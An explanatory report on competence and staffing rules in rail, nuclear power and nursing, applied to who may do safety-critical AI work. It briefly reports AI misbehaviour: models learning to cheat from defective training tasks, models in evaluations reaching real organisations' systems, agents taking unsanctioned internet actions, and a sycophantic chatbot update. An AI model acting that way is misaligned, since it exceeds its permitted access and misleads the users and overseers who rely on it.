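# Competence and staffing requirements in safety-critical AI development, and what talent shortages do to them

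## What competence and staffing requirements are

A competence requirement is a rule or criterion for the knowledge, training, experience or tested performance a person needs before doing a task. A staffing requirement is a rule on how many people must be present or employed, and in which roles. Industries where a mistake can kill already have such rules. Britain's regulations on safety-critical railway work, for instance, go back at least to 1994, according to *Developing and maintaining staff competence* (2016), guidance from the Office of Rail and Road, the country's rail regulator. For artificial intelligence, such rules raise the questions of who may do the work on which a system's safety depends, and whether the answer changes when such people are hard to find.

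Competence and staffing requirements can be laws, technical standards, contract terms or a company's own policies. Even voluntary guidance can have considerable influence. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, wrote *Managing competence for safety-related systems* (2007) with two engineering bodies. Organisations don't have to follow it, but those that do will normally be doing enough to comply with the law, and inspectors may refer to it as an illustration of good practice.

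### Competence and the evidence for it

Competence is the ability to do a defined task to a defined standard, reliably and under real working conditions. The Office of Rail and Road similarly describes performing activities "to a recognised standard on a regular basis". HSE also includes personal qualities, such as recognising one's own limitations and being willing to point them out, which would be hard to test in an examination.

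A driver illustrates the differences between qualification, credential, licence, experience and competence. Her qualification is the lessons she took and the test she passed. The card she received is a credential, a document in which a recognised body states that the holder met certain criteria. It is also a licence, because the law forbids her to drive without it. Her experience is the hours she has driven. Her competence on ice is her ability to keep the car on an icy road. She may lack that competence even with a licence and ten thousand hours of driving, if she drove all of them in a warm country.

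Accreditation is formal recognition that an organisation is fit to test, audit or certify others, so here the test centre would hold it, not the driver. European Union law uses the word in this sense. Regulation 765/2008, as published in the EU's legal database (EUR-Lex, 2021), defines accreditation as an attestation by a national body about a "conformity assessment body", meaning an organisation that checks whether products or services meet set requirements. An "accredited auditor" is therefore usually a firm, and its accreditation is only indirect evidence about the person it sends.

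*Adding questions on certifications and licenses to the Current Population Survey*, an article from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, defines certificates and licences as time-limited credentials, of which only a licence gives legal authority to work in an occupation. The criteria for a licence may combine degrees, assessments, apprenticeships and work experience. A licence is stronger evidence of competence the more closely those criteria match the task, and one based mostly on degrees can match it poorly.

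Some skills transfer between jobs better than others. At one extreme, according to HSE, someone who can wire connections from a diagram can probably do so anywhere, and an assessor can easily certify the skill. At the other, someone competent to write a car's engine management software may not know how a computer-based suspension fails, and until she learns that, she is not fully competent to write the suspension's software, even though both jobs are in the same industry. By the same reasoning, someone good at testing a chatbot for dangerous knowledge of chemistry may have little idea how a cybersecurity test goes wrong, so "AI expert" is too broad a description to settle who may do which work.

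### The safety-relevant roles in AI development

The relevant work falls into six roles. The examples of error come from one government body and two frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models.

- People who train models choose the data, tasks and rewards from which a model learns. A badly built task can teach the model to cheat, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) names defective training tasks as a disproportionately large contributor to misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour at odds with what the developers intend.
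- People who design and run model evaluations test a model for dangerous capabilities, unsafe tendencies or weak safeguards. An error here can turn the test into the accident: in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a misunderstanding with an outside partner left test machines online, and models gained access to the systems of three real organisations.
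- People who secure and monitor systems keep models within set limits and watch for breaches. If they watch the wrong place, harm goes unseen; the earliest of those three incidents dated to April 2026, and Anthropic found all of them only in late July.
- People who approve a release weigh the test results and decide whether users get the model. A wrong decision puts a fault in front of a great many people at once, as when OpenAI shipped a ChatGPT update that validated users' doubts and urged impulsive actions, a launch that OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes as "the wrong call".
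- Outside auditors examine a developer's systems or practices so that others need not take the developer's word. A missed finding gives false comfort to everyone who relies on the audit. Misses are a live possibility: Anthropic concedes that its own internal auditing before release gave no warning of misalignment as severe as the incidents later revealed.
- Inspectors and testers for government do similar work on the state's behalf. Their errors can leave ministers misinformed, or make the state itself a source of harm. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed in AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) that AI agents in its own tests took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

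The British regulators HSE and the Office of Rail and Road both apply their competence guidance to managers whose main contribution to safety is a financial or commercial decision. By that standard, an AI developer's competence requirements would cover the person who approves a release, even if she never works on the model. The rail regulator also expects one person in a small organisation to hold several roles. At an AI developer, the person who designed a test could then also be the one who judges whether it was good.

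### Requirements on a person, a team and an organisation

IEC 61508 is the main international standard for functional safety, the engineering discipline that makes control systems respond safely to faults, hazards and errors. Under the standard, as HSE quotes it, everyone involved in a safety activity, including managers, should have training, knowledge, experience and qualifications "relevant to the specific duties they have to perform". This requirement applies to individuals, so a check can establish that a named person met it on the day of the check.

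Someone who meets the competence requirements now may not meet them a year later. The Office of Rail and Road describes how learners progress from not knowing what they cannot do, through conscious effort, to nearly automatic performance, but warns that they can become incompetent again without realising it. HSE gives two causes: people develop bad habits in routine work, or they fail to keep up with changes in technology and good practice. The second cause should be the greater concern in AI, because the systems being tested change with every model generation. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced".

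Some requirements apply to a team or shift, such as a rule that a night coach must carry two drivers. The second driver can take over, and can notice if the first is falling asleep. The best argument for such minimum numbers is that employers who staff for an average day will be short of people when something goes wrong. The Office of Rail and Road describes the role of people as very important in normal running and vital in degraded running and emergencies, when somebody has to bring the system back under control. But a minimum number does not ensure ability, since two drivers who cannot handle ice still satisfy the rule. Competent individuals also do not always make a competent team, which is partly why the rail guidance emphasizes social and cognitive skills alongside technical ones.

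Requirements on an organisation make it responsible for having competent people and for keeping records that prove it. They are most useful when contractors are involved. Under British law, a company that brings in outside labour cannot transfer its duty of care by contract, and the Office of Rail and Road concludes that the client must verify the contractor's arrangements, whoever runs them. Anthropic had a similar problem with its testing partner. The mistake lay in what each side believed the other had done, so it could have happened even if both had excellent engineers. Anthropic chose to approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which is roughly how the rail regulator would have assigned it.

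An organisation's duty to ensure competence cannot guarantee that a competent person's judgement will count in a particular decision. OpenAI had experienced people try the ChatGPT update before launch, and some of them reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company launched it anyway because the formal tests looked good and trial users liked the model. A stricter competence requirement for the testers would probably have changed nothing, because they had already noticed something. The weakness was that decision-makers gave their reports too little weight, and OpenAI later committed to blocking launches on qualitative signals even when the metrics look good. According to the Office of Rail and Road, developing competence does not guarantee safety, but it makes good performance more predictable.

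### What "shortage" can mean

Employers readily complain of shortages, but the word has no agreed meaning. *How Do We Know Occupational Labor Shortages Exist?* (Barnow, Trutko and Piatak, 2013) strictly defines a shortage as a sustained imbalance in which employers want more workers than are available and willing to work at the prevailing wage and conditions in a particular place. Because the imbalance must be sustained, a post that took four months to fill doesn't qualify. The wage condition matters more, because it leaves open the possibility that higher pay would end the shortage.

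"Talent shortage" can refer to at least three different problems. In one, posts stay empty at the pay on offer because the people who could do the work are doing something else. The remedy is better pay or working conditions, though a raise by one employer may only move the shortage elsewhere, such as when a company hires away a regulator's inspector.

In another kind of shortage, there are many applicants but few experienced people. Higher pay does little in the short run, because nobody has eight years of practice in a field that is three years old. The remedy is supervised work. HSE allows a person with minor shortfalls in competence to take on a very similar role under precautions such as closer supervision, and its web guidance recommends a suitable balance between competence and supervision. The Office of Rail and Road describes a supervisor as a competent person who takes responsibility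 for the work of someone not yet competent. Training newcomers therefore takes up the time of the people who are already scarce, so the shortage gets worse before it improves.

The hardest condition is when too few people in the world can do the work, whatever the pay, so one employer can hire only by leaving another short. Higher pay still helps over years by drawing people into training, but over months employers can only change how the work is done or do less of it. This condition is plausible for some specialisms in AI safety because the field is small, but an unfilled vacancy does not prove it.

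A team can also be understaffed because its employer never created the posts. Calling this a shortage hides a decision about priorities. Companies can move people when they want to. In 2026, Anthropic temporarily redirected roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and also rotated researchers into safeguards work. A product engineer may not be competent at security in the first week, for the reason shown in the suspension example, but the transfer suggests that the number of people on such work was partly a choice.

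### Formal and practical relaxation

One response to a shortage of competent people is to relax the requirement. A formal relaxation changes the written rule, delays it or exempts somebody from it. For example, a legislature might cut the experience an auditor needs from five years to three, postpone the start date, or exempt small firms. Anyone can read the new text and dispute it.

In a practical relaxation, the written requirement stays the same but the actual competence or staffing falls. Suppose a company requires a qualified reviewer to examine every new training task, and its ten reviewers have 300 hours a week between them. With 100 tasks a week, each task gets three hours of review. If the same reviewers receive 300 tasks, each task gets only one hour, a cut of two thirds, yet the company still complies with its rule. Fatigue can have a similar effect, since HSE notes that poor physical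 or mental fitness can compromise the competence of people who are well qualified on paper.

Some practical relaxations break a rule, and others do not. The Office of Rail and Road distinguishes an error, which is unintended, from a violation, which is a deliberate departure from procedure, usually made to get the job done despite the constraints. A reviewer who signs without reading commits a violation, but the reviewer who has one hour instead of three breaks no rule. An auditor who checks only for compliance will find nothing wrong in the second case. The auditor would need rosters, workloads and new tests of performance to see the change.

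Something close to this happened at Anthropic in spring 2026. The company was producing training environments (the tasks and scoring rules on which a model practises) faster than its systems could vet them. A human had to judge each environment that the automated checks flagged, and reviewers sometimes dismissed sound warnings as false alarms. Anthropic says the work outgrew its review process and does not blame a lack of qualified applicants. It froze changes to its production environments for roughly a month, rebuilt the review process and required a new certification for every environment it had fixed. During the freeze it flagged more than a tenth of the environments in use. So a company can avoid relaxing its requirements, at least if it is willing to slow down for a while.

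Relaxing a requirement does not always reduce safety. Dropping a requirement for a degree that has little to do with the task, for example, may let better people in. Shortages are also not the only reason requirements are relaxed. A fair test is whether the requirement would have survived if qualified people had been plentiful. A legislature that postpones an audit duty because there are too few auditors has relaxed it because of a shortage. If it does so because companies object to the expense, the cause is different, and training more auditors will not restore the duty.

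## How a competence requirement is set and checked

Safety-critical industries derive each competence requirement from the work itself, to avoid lowering a requirement without knowing what they are giving up. Suppose a company asks for five years' experience only because its last job advertisement did. If applicants become scarce and it accepts three years instead, it cannot say what it has lost, because nobody worked out what the five years were for. The Office of Rail and Road sets out the method for deriving requirements as a cycle of 15 principles in five phases. In outline, an organisation lists its tasks, finds those where a mistake is dangerous, works out what a person must know and be able to do, decides what evidence to accept, authorises named people, rechecks them, and takes them off the work if they fall short.

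### From tasks to a standard

The task list has to cover what people actually do as well as what the procedures require. Each task is then assessed for risk in normal running, in degraded running (with something broken or missing) and in emergencies. The rail regulator points out that people are more likely to perform badly at tasks they seldom do, and may then find it harder to bring the situation back under control. Ranking tasks by hours spent can therefore understate the importance of evacuating a train, which a driver may never do in a whole career. New equipment that needs less maintenance can also make poor performance more likely, because the maintainers get less practice.

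The organisation next identifies the risks that its other controls already address. If an automatic brake stops any train that passes a red signal, the driver's attention is no longer the only protection, and the competence requirement has to cover only the risk that remains. The argument over smaller nuclear crews depends on this step, because a better design can reduce what people need to be able to do.

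The remaining requirements become a written standard, clear enough that two assessors would judge the same person the same way. National vocational standards generally need additions to cover degraded operation and emergencies, and a company may need its own standard for a particular manufacturer's equipment.

American nuclear regulation uses much the same logic under the name "systems approach to training". The definition is in *General staffing, training, personnel qualifications, and human factors requirements*, part of the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations. A plant operator analyses the jobs, derives learning objectives from them, builds training on those objectives, evaluates whether trainees have mastered them, and revises the training based on how trained people perform on the job. The last step is the most demanding, because if people pass and then work badly,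 the operator has to treat that as evidence against its own training.

### Evidence, authorisation and withdrawal

An assessor can watch someone work, with or without warning, test them in a simulator, stage an incident, read their log book, or set a written or oral test. According to the Office of Rail and Road, the choice of method should depend on how complex and risky the task is, whether anybody would catch an error, and how quickly an error would do harm. For rare events and emergencies, it allows questioning only as a supplement, since "knowledge alone cannot be assumed to infer competence". A simulation should reproduce the pressures of the real job, such as short time limits.

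Assessors need to be competent in assessing and in the work they assess, and both skills go out of date. Someone with only one can still collect observations, but would generally pass them to someone with both. The regulator also warns companies against relying on a one-off outside qualification instead of training assessors in the company's own system.

A successful assessment ends in a record that names the activity, the standard, the assessor and an expiry date. For some work the company also issues an "authority to work", which can restrict the holder to one place or a few tasks. Managers should then roster only people whose authorisation is current, and staff may refuse work outside their authorisation without penalty unless they have adequate supervision. According to the rail guidance, managers may still ask them to do such work by mistake, in an emergency, or because nobody else is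 available or no supervisor is free to check. The last two reasons are small-scale staff shortages. The work is delayed if the refusal stands, and otherwise the competence requirement is relaxed in practice.

When an assessment expires, the person should stop doing the activity until they pass again. An incident, a marked lapse in performance or a long spell away from the task can make reassessment due sooner. The regulator sets no universal interval between assessments. It expects companies to choose one based on risk, complexity and how often ordinary work exercises the skill, and to record their reasons. *SC40*, a safety code of the British public research body STFC, calls for functional safety training to be repeated at least every five years, but five years would span many generations of AI models.

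Someone who fails an assessment may retrain and try again, or continue under direct supervision. If retraining is unlikely to help, the company moves them to other work. Inspectors from the rail regulator, ORR, mostly assess the company's competence system rather than individual workers, and they pay more attention where the risks are greater. A weak assessor inside the company could therefore mislead the inspector as well.

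### The competence clause of IEC 61508

The rail guidance describes a process, while IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, concentrates on the factors an organisation must consider when deciding how much competence is enough. Process Engineering's *Briefing* explains that the standard's second edition, published in 2010, extended the binding competence requirement from people who carried out functional safety assessments to everyone with a defined activity.

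*Competency Based Assessment in Functional Safety* (2013), a conference paper, picks out two of the factors in the clause, the person's responsibilities and the supervision she needs, along with a duty to keep assessing competence. The full list in clause 6 of the standard's first part is longer:

- the person's responsibilities
- the level of supervision required
- the possible consequences if the safety system fails
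- the system's safety integrity level, a four-step scale of how dependable a safety function must be
- the novelty of the design, the design procedures or the application
- previous experience, and how well it fits the duties and the technology
- the type of competence the circumstances call for, including leadership and decision-making
- engineering knowledge of the application area and the technology
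- safety engineering knowledge suited to the technology
- knowledge of the legal and regulatory framework
- the relevance of qualifications to the activity

The organisation must specify and assess competence more rigorously when the consequences are graver, the integrity level is higher or the design is newer. But the clause doesn't specify a number of years, a degree or a pass mark. One standard can therefore cover both a lift and a chemical plant, but two companies can also reach different answers about the same job. An outsider can judge between them only if both wrote down their reasoning. IEC 61511, the related standard for process plants, accordingly requires companies to address and document a similar list, as Primatech, a safety consultancy, notes. The 61508 Association's *Competence Guidelines* say the task can look daunting and recommend simply starting, then documenting, challenging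 and reviewing the results.

### Licensing the people in a nuclear control room

Nuclear power also requires a government licence, simulator tests and a minimum number of staff. In the United States, the rules for operators' licences are in 10 CFR Part 55 (Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations). With narrow exceptions, such as supervised trainees, only licensed people may handle a reactor's controls, meaning the mechanisms that directly change its power level or reactivity. Operators are licensed to do this work, and senior operators may also direct others.

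Candidates complete the plant's training programme, pass a medical examination, and carry out control manipulations that significantly affect the reactor, on the plant or a suitable simulator. They then take a written examination and an operating test, part of it in a simulator. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, changes the content of these tests from time to time. According to its slides in *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026), it has moved the testing of generic fundamentals, the knowledge common to all plants, into each site's own written examination, and has tied the grading of errors in the operating test more closely to their significance for safety.

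An NRC licence covers only the facility for which it was issued, so an experienced operator who moves to another plant needs a new one. The licence lasts six years, during which the operator goes through requalification in cycles of up to two years, with a written examination in each cycle and an operating test every year. She must also work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts per calendar quarter. If she falls below that, however experienced she is, she must work 40 hours under supervision before she returns to licensed duties.

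Reactor operators must be licensed, and a table in 10 CFR 50.54(m) sets how many of them must be on site. A plant with one operating unit needs two senior operators and two operators per shift. A plant with two operating units run from one control room needs two senior operators and three operators. While a unit is running, a senior operator must be in the control room and another licensed person must be at the controls. An inspector can enforce most of these rules by counting the licensed staff present.

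The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania exposed a weakness that more staff might not have fixed. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed that the system had sent the valve a signal to close, which the crew took to mean that it had closed. They then misread the state of the reactor and cut back the emergency cooling. The NRC afterwards required every shift to have a shift technical advisor, who could stand back and diagnose problems while the others operated the plant. The advisor needed a degree in engineering or science, or the equivalent, and specific training in how the plant behaves in accidents. From 1985, the NRC also let a suitably qualified senior operator combine the role with their own, which saved a post but meant that the advisor also had operating duties.

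The equipment also needed fixing. The NRC's newest reactor rules require direct indication of whether safety equipment is working, and eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* gives the example of showing whether a relief valve is open or closed.

### NuScale's smaller crew

The table stops at three units. NuScale, an American reactor company, designed a plant with up to twelve small reactors, or modules, run from a single control room. Repeating the single-unit row twelve times would require 48 licensed people per shift, which nobody thought sensible, so NuScale had to show how many people the work required.

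NuScale's case began with the design of its modules, which shut down and cool themselves by natural processes such as convection. The safety analysis therefore does not rely on operators to act in the accidents the plant must be able to withstand. NuScale analysed the tasks that remained and tested the proposed crew in a control-room simulator. Crews worked through scenarios chosen for their heavy workload, including trouble in several modules at once. Observers assessed whether the crews completed their tasks, how heavy their workload was and how well they understood the state of the plant. The NRC accepted a crew of six licensed operators when it approved the original design in 2020, and in 2021 accepted a revised plan with three operators and no separate shift technical advisor.

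This is better evidence than most staffing rules have, because it comes from watching the smaller crew work under strain. But NuScale ran the tests itself, on a simulation of a plant that did not yet exist, and the participants knew that something would go wrong. The tests therefore don't show how attentive a crew would be on a quiet night shift in the plant's eighth year. For this reason, the case for the smaller crew depends mostly on the reactor design. If the reactors are safe when the crew does nothing, a mistake in estimating the crew's workload matters much less.

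### What Part 53 changed

The NRC has since written this reasoning into general rules. On 26 March 2026 it finalised Part 53, an optional route for licensing advanced reactors (Beveridge & Diamond, *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*, 2026). Part 53 divides plants into two classes by design and regulates the staff of each class differently, without a crew table.

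A "self-reliant-mitigation facility" meets the safety criteria without depending on human action to deal with the events in its safety analysis, as the law firm Perkins Coie explains. Every other plant is an "interaction-dependent-mitigation facility". The NRC decides each plant's class when it approves the licence.

Interaction-dependent plants keep individually licensed operators and senior operators. The applicant proposes their numbers, positions and qualifications, and must show through human factors analysis (the study of what people can reliably do with given equipment) that they suffice in every mode of operation. Once the NRC has approved the plan, eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* obliges the plant to maintain that crew. The approved number is as binding as the old table, but it applies only to that plant. It is also much harder to check, because a reviewer has to follow the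 analysis. The NRC wrote new guidance for its own staff because the existing guidance might not suit other reactor technologies. Flexible rules need more expertise at the regulator, which is an easily overlooked problem when the regulator is short of people too.

At self-reliant plants, "generally licensed reactor operators" replace individually licensed operators. There must be enough of them to monitor the fuelled reactors continually and keep somebody responsible at all times. The employer trains and examines them under a programme the NRC has approved, and eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operator training, examination, and proficiency programs* sets out the conditions. The employer must let an NRC representative attend the examinations. An operator who fails or doesn't complete requalification comes off duty until she has had any necessary retraining and passed a retake. But the employer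 may waive examination requirements if its approved programme provides for that.

These operators still have serious duties, even though the plant is supposed to need no human help. They must be able to start a shutdown at once from wherever they are working. One of them has to supervise most changes to the reactor core, and the employer may not give that person other duties during that time. In an emergency, a generally licensed operator can approve a departure from the plant's licence conditions to protect the public, which takes a lot of judgement.

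Under Part 53 in the eCFR, the shift technical advisor is a function rather than a separate post. Every staffing plan must describe how engineering expertise will be available to the shift in all plant conditions, for situations that procedures and training do not cover. The expert must know the plant and hold either a relevant bachelor's degree or a professional engineer's licence. Since no separate post is required, a plant could presumably propose an engineer on call.

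### Design or shortage?

The earlier test was whether a requirement would have survived if qualified people had been plentiful. On that test, a lack of operators does not explain the NuScale reduction, because a plant with twelve self-cooling modules would not have needed 48 operators per shift however many were available. NuScale did have a commercial motive, since a large crew would have made small reactors expensive to run. But high wage costs are a different problem from a shortage, and neither would have made the smaller crew safe if the design had been ordinary.

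Part 53 similarly relies on plant design, because only plants that meet the criteria can use the lighter regime. The motives around the rule were speed and cost. The NRC said the rule would give designers and operators more flexibility while maintaining safety, and expected it to reduce exemptions and improve regulatory efficiency.

The change in who examines the operators is less clear-cut. A safer reactor justifies less scrutiny of its operators, but that doesn't make their employer the right body to examine them. Handing over the examinations also saves the regulator's examiners time, and the NRC lists "efficient use of examiner resources" among its recent improvements. This suggests that the NRC considered its own capacity, but it is far from proof that examiners were scarce.

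In May 2026 the NRC published draft rules for microreactors, *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026), meant to allow rapid licensing and large numbers of reactors. National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* (2026) notes that the NRC asked for comments on remote and autonomous operation. Hundreds of small reactors with conventional crews would need far more licensed operators than the same number of autonomous ones, so the prospect of a shortage could be part of the appeal of autonomous operation. The entry conditions still concern the reactor, and include a limit on the radiation dose at the site boundary after an accident and a proposed limit of ten metric tons of fuel.

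In September 2026 the NRC also proposed more flexibility in licensing control-room staff, as part of a broad overhaul of its reactor rules. According to *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026), the overhaul would apply to both existing and new plants, and the NRC says it wants to address outdated requirements and support efficient deployment. The added flexibility might be only a simpler application. But existing reactors have not become safer by design since their last licence, so if the proposal lowers what their operators must be able to do, the NRC will need another justification, such as better evidence about which tests matter.

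### Years and degrees against tested performance

Employers use years of experience and degrees as proxies because they tend to go with competence, but neither measures it directly. The alternatives assess something closer to the task itself and cost more.

| Evidence | What it measures | What it costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of experience | Time spent near the work | Very little to check | Whether the practice was relevant, recent or any good |
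| A degree | Past study of a broad subject | Little for the employer, years for the candidate | The particular task, and anything forgotten since |
| A written examination | Knowledge on the day | Writing, guarding and marking the questions | Skill, speed and teamwork |
| A simulator test | Performance on a sample of events | A faithful simulator, competent assessors, time off shift | Events nobody thought to simulate |
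| Supervised work and its records | Performance on real cases | The time of experienced people | Emergencies, which seldom come up in the training period |

The costs in the fourth row continue after the simulator is built. Under Part 53, as published in the eCFR, a plant that uses a simulator must keep testing its performance for as long as it is in use, make its reactor models match the latest fuel load, and promptly correct discrepancies or justify leaving them. The plant must also keep the test results for four years or until newer ones replace them. Without this upkeep, the simulator would gradually stop matching the reactor, and operators would learn skills that no longer fit it. A simulated environment for AI work would probably go out of date faster.

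Proxies are hardest to defend when a direct test is available and the employer relies on a credential because it is cheaper. They are more defensible when nobody can write the test. Of the roles discussed here, Part 53 requires a degree or an engineer's licence only for the person who helps when procedures and training no longer cover the situation. An examiner cannot stage an event that no one has foreseen, so the rule relies on broad education and familiarity with the plant. Even these support only a guess about how the person will perform, since an engineer with a good degree may freeze and an operator without one may have seen a similar event before.

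### An illustration: approving the isolation of a test environment

The following case is hypothetical, and no regulator or company has adopted the requirement it leads to. A developer wants to find out whether a new model can break into computer networks, and a contractor has built target machines for it to attack. Before the evaluation starts, one person must approve the isolation by confirming that the model cannot reach anything outside the test. In the incidents of 2026, misconfigured evaluations did let models reach real systems.

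The developer first lists the approver's tasks. The approver reads the test plan, agrees with the contractor on who is responsible for each connection, tries to reach the outside world from inside the environment, looks for passwords or access keys the model could find, checks that the alarms and the stop button work, and signs off. She repeats these tasks if anyone changes the set-up afterwards.

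Some of these tasks are more dangerous to get wrong than others. Everybody notices if the stop button fails in rehearsal, but if a connection is left open, the evaluation runs normally, and the first sign of trouble may come from a stranger whose server the model has entered. The riskiest tasks are therefore the search for ways out, the search for keys, the agreement with the contractor, and the repeat check after a late change, which happens rarely and usually in a hurry.

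Before setting the competence requirement for the person who checks that a test environment is isolated, the developer should see how much of her work the design could remove. If the machines have no physical link to any outside network, she has far fewer routes to search and mainly has to confirm that the link is absent. If the test needs a connection to download software, she must also know how traffic can slip through permitted services, how cloud access keys work, and what models of this kind have tried before. She must be able to find a fault that somebody else overlooked, and be willing to say no to a team that has been waiting for days.

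Under the factors in IEC 61508, the severe consequences and the novelty both call for a rigorous specification. *Competency framework for independent safety assessors*, from the IET, a British engineering institution, distinguishes practitioners, who can work without supervision, from experts, who also know how systems have failed in the past and can work in novel situations. The developer might accept a practitioner for an environment it has used before, but insist on an expert for a new contractor or a much more capable model.

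Ten years in network security would be relevant evidence, but the developer can test the central skill, finding leaks, directly. It plants a leak in each of several copies of the environment, adds some clean copies to penalize false alarms, and sees what the candidate finds. A person who misses a fraction *p* of leaks has a chance of (1 − *p*)^*n* of finding all *n* of them. Someone who misses 26 per cent still has about a one in twenty chance of a perfect score on ten leaks. The test needs about 30 leaks to make a perfect score equally unlikely for someone who misses 10 per cent, and about 60 for someone who misses 5 per cent. All this assumes that the planted leaks resemble real ones and that each is an independent test of skill. Since even someone who passes a demanding test may have a serious miss rate, the developer has reason to add a second approver or a physical barrier. If both approvers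 work from the same checklist, they are likely to miss some of the same leaks, so the second adds less protection than multiplying their miss rates would imply.

The test cannot show whether she would resist pressure from the waiting team. The developer could check this by having her approve several real environments alongside an authorised colleague who takes responsibility for the result, and by staging one late change an hour before a deadline.

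Her authorisation would then state that it covers environments of a named type, built by named suppliers, for models up to the present generation. It would exclude any environment she helped to build. It might expire after six months or when a markedly more capable model arrives, whichever comes first. A missed leak would suspend it until the developer had found out why and she had passed a new test. Repeated misses would end it.

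The developer still has to decide how many approvers it needs. Suppose it has authorised only one, and she is on holiday with the evaluation due tomorrow. A capable network engineer offers to sign, but he has not taken the test and nobody authorised is free to check his work. Under the written rule, the evaluation has to wait until the approver returns.

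## What competence and staffing rules do for safety

Making the evaluation wait for its approver delays the developer, which is worthwhile only if rules like this prevent harm. Almost no one has tested that by experiment. Governments don't choose at random which airlines may hire inexperienced pilots, so researchers have to compare places or periods that also differ in other ways. The best evidence comes from hospitals, where enough patients die for researchers to detect a modest change in the death rate. Airliners crash so rarely that researchers mostly study pilots' training results instead.

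### Nurses per patient

In July 2016, the Australian state of Queensland set minimum nurse numbers for adult medical and surgical wards in 27 public hospitals. The wards had to average at least one nurse for every four patients on morning and afternoon shifts, and one for every seven at night. *Effects of nurse-to-patient ratio legislation on nurse staffing and patient mortality* (McHugh, Aiken and colleagues, 2021) compared these hospitals with 28 others that treated similar patients but did not have to follow the rule. It used data on about 489,000 patients from before the rule and two years afterwards.

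The odds of a patient dying within 30 days fell by 11 per cent in the hospitals with the rule and rose by 7 per cent in the comparison hospitals, though that rise could easily have been chance. (When deaths are rare, odds are almost the same as probability.) The comparison group makes this study stronger than most, since a better drug or a mild flu season would have helped both groups. The odds of death in the hospitals with the rule ended up about 17 per cent lower than if they had followed the same course as the comparison hospitals (0.89 / 1.07 = 0.83). The published margins of error imply a range of very roughly 7 to 26 per cent.

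In their slides, *RN4CAST Australia*, Aiken, McHugh and colleagues (2021) put the number of deaths avoided at 145, or about one for every 1,100 patients treated at the 27 hospitals in the second period. The hospitals also saved more than twice the cost of the extra nurses, because patients went home sooner and fewer came back.

The study's main weakness is that the government chose which hospitals the rule applied to. The research digest 2 Minute Medicine notes that patients in those hospitals were generally sicker already and that the two groups of hospitals were not matched. Anything else that improved in those 27 hospitals between 2016 and 2018 would look like an effect of the rule. The staffing figures came from two surveys of nurses, with response rates of 32 and 27 per cent, and only 36 of the 55 hospitals had reliable staffing measures. Queensland's health department, which had introduced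 the rule, helped fund the study.

McHugh and colleagues partly addressed the worry about other improvements in a further analysis, which tested whether deaths fell where staffing improved. They found 7 per cent lower odds of death for each patient taken off a nurse's workload. The margin of error runs from 1 to 14 per cent, so this is only just distinguishable from no effect. Taking one patient off each nurse's workload would account for less than half of the 17 per cent gap. Both estimates are imprecise and may not conflict, but it's quite possible that something besides extra nurses helped.

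Staffing rules could plausibly improve safety by giving each worker more time to notice problems. Before the nurse staffing rule, nearly a third of the nurses surveyed said they had too few staff to detect early signs that a patient was getting worse. A nurse with eight patients sees each of them half as often as an equally competent nurse with four. A reviewer of AI training tasks has a similar problem when the time for each task falls from three hours to one.

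*Cost-effectiveness of eliminating hospital understaffing by nursing staff* compares each ward's staffing with that ward's own average, using 626,313 admissions to 185 units in four English hospital trusts. A patient's risk of death rose by 8 per cent for each of their first five days on a ward with fewer registered nurse hours than usual. The comparison largely removes permanent differences between hospitals, but not differences between days, such as when a winter virus sends nurses home sick and fills the beds with severely ill patients in the same week. The study also doesn't test whether a legal minimum would raise staffing levels.

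### Workloads and degrees in nine countries

The largest European study has a weaker design because it compares hospitals at one point in time. *Nurse staffing and education and hospital mortality in nine European countries* (Aiken, Sloane and colleagues, 2014) combined the records of 422,730 surgical patients aged 50 or over in 300 hospitals with a survey of 26,516 nurses. Each extra patient per nurse was associated with 7 per cent higher odds of death within 30 days, while each ten-percentage-point increase in the share of nurses with a bachelor's degree was associated with 7 per cent lower odds.

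The study illustrates this with two hospitals. In the first, 60 per cent of nurses have degrees and each nurse has six patients. In the second, 30 per cent have degrees and each nurse has eight. Mortality would be almost 30 per cent lower in the first. If the second had the study's average death rate of 1.3 per cent, the difference would be about four deaths per thousand patients.

These results depend heavily on statistical adjustment. When the researchers allowed only for differences between countries, neither workload nor degrees had any visible relationship with deaths (the odds ratios were 1.005 and 1.000, where 1 means no relationship). The relationship appeared once they put both factors into one model and adjusted for the patients' illnesses and operations and for the hospitals' size, technology, teaching status and working environment. The adjusted results could well be right, because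 large teaching hospitals may employ more nurses and also take the riskiest patients, which would hide the benefit in the unadjusted figures. But they depend on the model including everything important, and Aiken and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured factors could have affected the results.

Of these findings, only the one about degrees concerns a competence requirement. Every nurse surveyed in Spain and Norway had a degree, so the finding must come from differences within the other seven countries. Hospitals with many graduates may also be in richer cities, pay better or have better managers. The study could not link patients to individual nurses, so it could not test whether the graduates' own patients did better. The finding is moderate evidence that a degree is associated with something useful in nursing.

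Data from Queensland provide a rough check on studies of this type. Before the rule, a comparison between its hospitals found a 12 per cent increase in the likelihood of death per extra patient. The later analysis of changes over time found about 7 per cent. Comparing different hospitals may therefore exaggerate the effect, although the two estimates are too uncertain to confirm this. *Consensus Development Project (CDP)* describes an earlier review of 35 studies, almost all comparisons at one point in time, which found strong evidence that lower staffing goes with more deaths and falls. Studies with the same bias would also agree with each other, so the less common studies of change over time deserve more weight.

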